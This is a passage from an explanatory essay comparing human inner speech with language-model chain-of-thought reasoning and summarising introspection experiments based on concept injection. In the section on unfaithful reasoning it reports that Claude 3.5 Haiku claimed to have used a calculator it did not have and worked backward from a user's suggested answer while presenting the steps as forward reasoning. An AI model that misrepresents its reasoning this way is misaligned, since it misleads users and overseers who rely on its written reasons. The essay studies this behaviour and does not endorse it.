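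Buckner describes evidence that inner speech helps adults much as Vygotsky thought it helped children. People are worse at finding their bearings in a room by combining its shape with another cue, such as the colour of a wall, while silently repeating unrelated sentences. People who report almost no inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but in one study they were not significantly worse at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several and not the medium of all reasoning.

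In one experiment, prompting a version of GPT-3 to think step by step raised its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. One explanation is that written steps connect facts that seldom appear together. Many texts mention Dallas with Texas, and many mention Texas with Austin, so a model that writes "Texas" can use what it learned from both.

Inner speech and written reasoning differ in what the words can be checked against. A four-year-old who talks herself through a drawing can see the paper and feel the pencil, whereas a text-only model can only read back its own words. Buckner's larger systems partly make up for this. In a robot that Google researchers built, separate programs describe the scene in words and report whether each action worked, and a language model plans what to do next. When told that a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter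 one. The model still received only text, but some of that text described what was in front of the robot.

Written steps can also help even when they have no meaning. Buckner reports that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models to produce rows of dots before answering. The models solved between 94% and 100% of two kinds of artificial problem that they couldn't solve without the dots. Each dot gave the model another position at which to compute, and later positions could use the results. Hao and colleagues note that this works best when many parts of a problem can be solved at the same time. Dots are less suited to a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result, because a dot can't carry that result back to the model's first layer as a written number can.

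### When the written reasons are not the real ones

If writing dots can help a model, a sensible-looking explanation might also help for reasons unrelated to its content. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was using the square root of 64. The trace of its internal computation confirmed that it was using that method.

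In the second problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it had no way to work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. In the third, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked out the product by hand and got 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. When they gave a wrong suggestion in the square-root problem, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64.

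The model did use the 0.8 it had written, multiplying it by 5. But the text presented the 0.8 as a step toward the final answer, when the model had actually worked backward from that answer to get it. A reader who had only the chain of thought couldn't have known this. People do something similar when they choose an item because of its position and sincerely say they chose it for its quality.

These three examples come from a model released in 2024, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. The examples show that a chain of thought can misrepresent the reasoning behind it, but not how often this happens. A researcher can test whether a written step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without relying on that step. Even if the answer changes, unwritten reasoning may also have contributed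 to the original answer.

### Asking a model what is in its states

A model might be able to report some of its latent reasoning if asked. The addition example counts against this, but the researchers there had to reconstruct what the model was doing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put something into the model's states himself, so he knew what an accurate report should mention.

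He found a direction for a word, such as "bread", by comparing the model's state for that word with its average state for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the direction to its states, and asked whether it noticed a thought and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote that it noticed something before it mentioned bread. Otherwise it might have written "bread" because of the injection and then inferred the thought from its own words.

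Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time with the most effective layer and strength. With no injection, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Lindsey also injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to say yes. But the model's success depended on being told what to expect. When he only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

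Another of his experiments is closer to the case of the woman who took back "stubborn". He forced Opus 4.1 to give an out-of-place reply, "bread", and in its next turn the model said the word was an accident. When he retroactively injected the direction for bread into the model's states from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from those earlier states. The model may only have been judging whether the word fitted them, but the woman did roughly the same with her own unspoken meaning. The comparison is limited because a researcher supplied the model's meaning.

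Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with two large text-only models and 821 concepts. The percentages leave out garbled and off-topic replies:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

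When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly identified the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When the models name the right concept, it is probably because the injection makes them more likely to output that word.

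A good part of what looks like noticing may be a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At many layers, an injection made Qwen say that another model had received a thought about as often as it said so of itself. At one of the better layers, 29% of the time it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts more often than it made these absurd claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect at some layers.

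Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Lindsey advised them, so their work isn't an independent check. They found features in later layers that make the model answer "No" by default, and features in earlier layers that respond to many kinds of injection and switch the later ones off. They also found that the features that detect an injection are largely separate from those that name it, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion. When they removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, though false alarms rose from none to 7%.

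### Why a model's report is weaker evidence than James's

Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, Gemma reported noticing a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% without one. It had learned from people's writing how to describe noticing thoughts, but its reports didn't depend on whether a thought had been injected. Macar and colleagues studied successive versions of another model, OLMo, and found that accurate detection first appeared when developers trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, whether or not those answers were about introspection.

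James had also learned to describe his mind from other people, but his account of the intention to speak contradicted the psychologists he had read, so he almost certainly didn't copy it from them. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was what you would expect from a model that had read arithmetic lessons. If it had said that it estimated the total and found the last digit separately, that would have been much better evidence of introspection, because few lessons describe addition that way.

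James's readers can also compare his description with their own experience, and they have good reason to think their minds are like his. They don't have that reason when a model describes its states. When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". We know from the injection that constellations were in its states, but not that they appeared vividly. People often write about their own thoughts that way, and the model could have learned the phrasing from them.

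With injection, researchers can change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. James had no such check, because nobody could look inside his head to see whether the intention was there, or remove it and ask him again. A report that changes with the model's internal state is therefore better evidence than the same words in an ordinary conversation. So far, this check supports only very short reports, mostly that something unusual is present.

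### What latent reasoning owes to text

None of this shows that a model's reasoning is independent of the texts it learned from. Coconut's training gradually replaced written reasoning steps with latent ones. The repeating model didn't need such training, but everything it could reason about came from its training text or its prompt.

The method Haiku used for 36 + 59 is a harder case, because the model probably didn't copy it from any description. But a model that learns only from text can still develop a new method. Similarly, a pupil who practises with a book of sums may find a shortcut that the book never mentions, even though she learned from the book what counts as a right answer.

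Suppose every text a text-only model had read put Dallas in Oklahoma. The model could still reason silently from Dallas to Oklahoma to Oklahoma City, and a researcher who replaced Oklahoma with California in the model's internal state would still get "Sacramento". The latent step would be as real as the one through Texas, but the model's original answer would be wrong because its training texts were wrong about Dallas.
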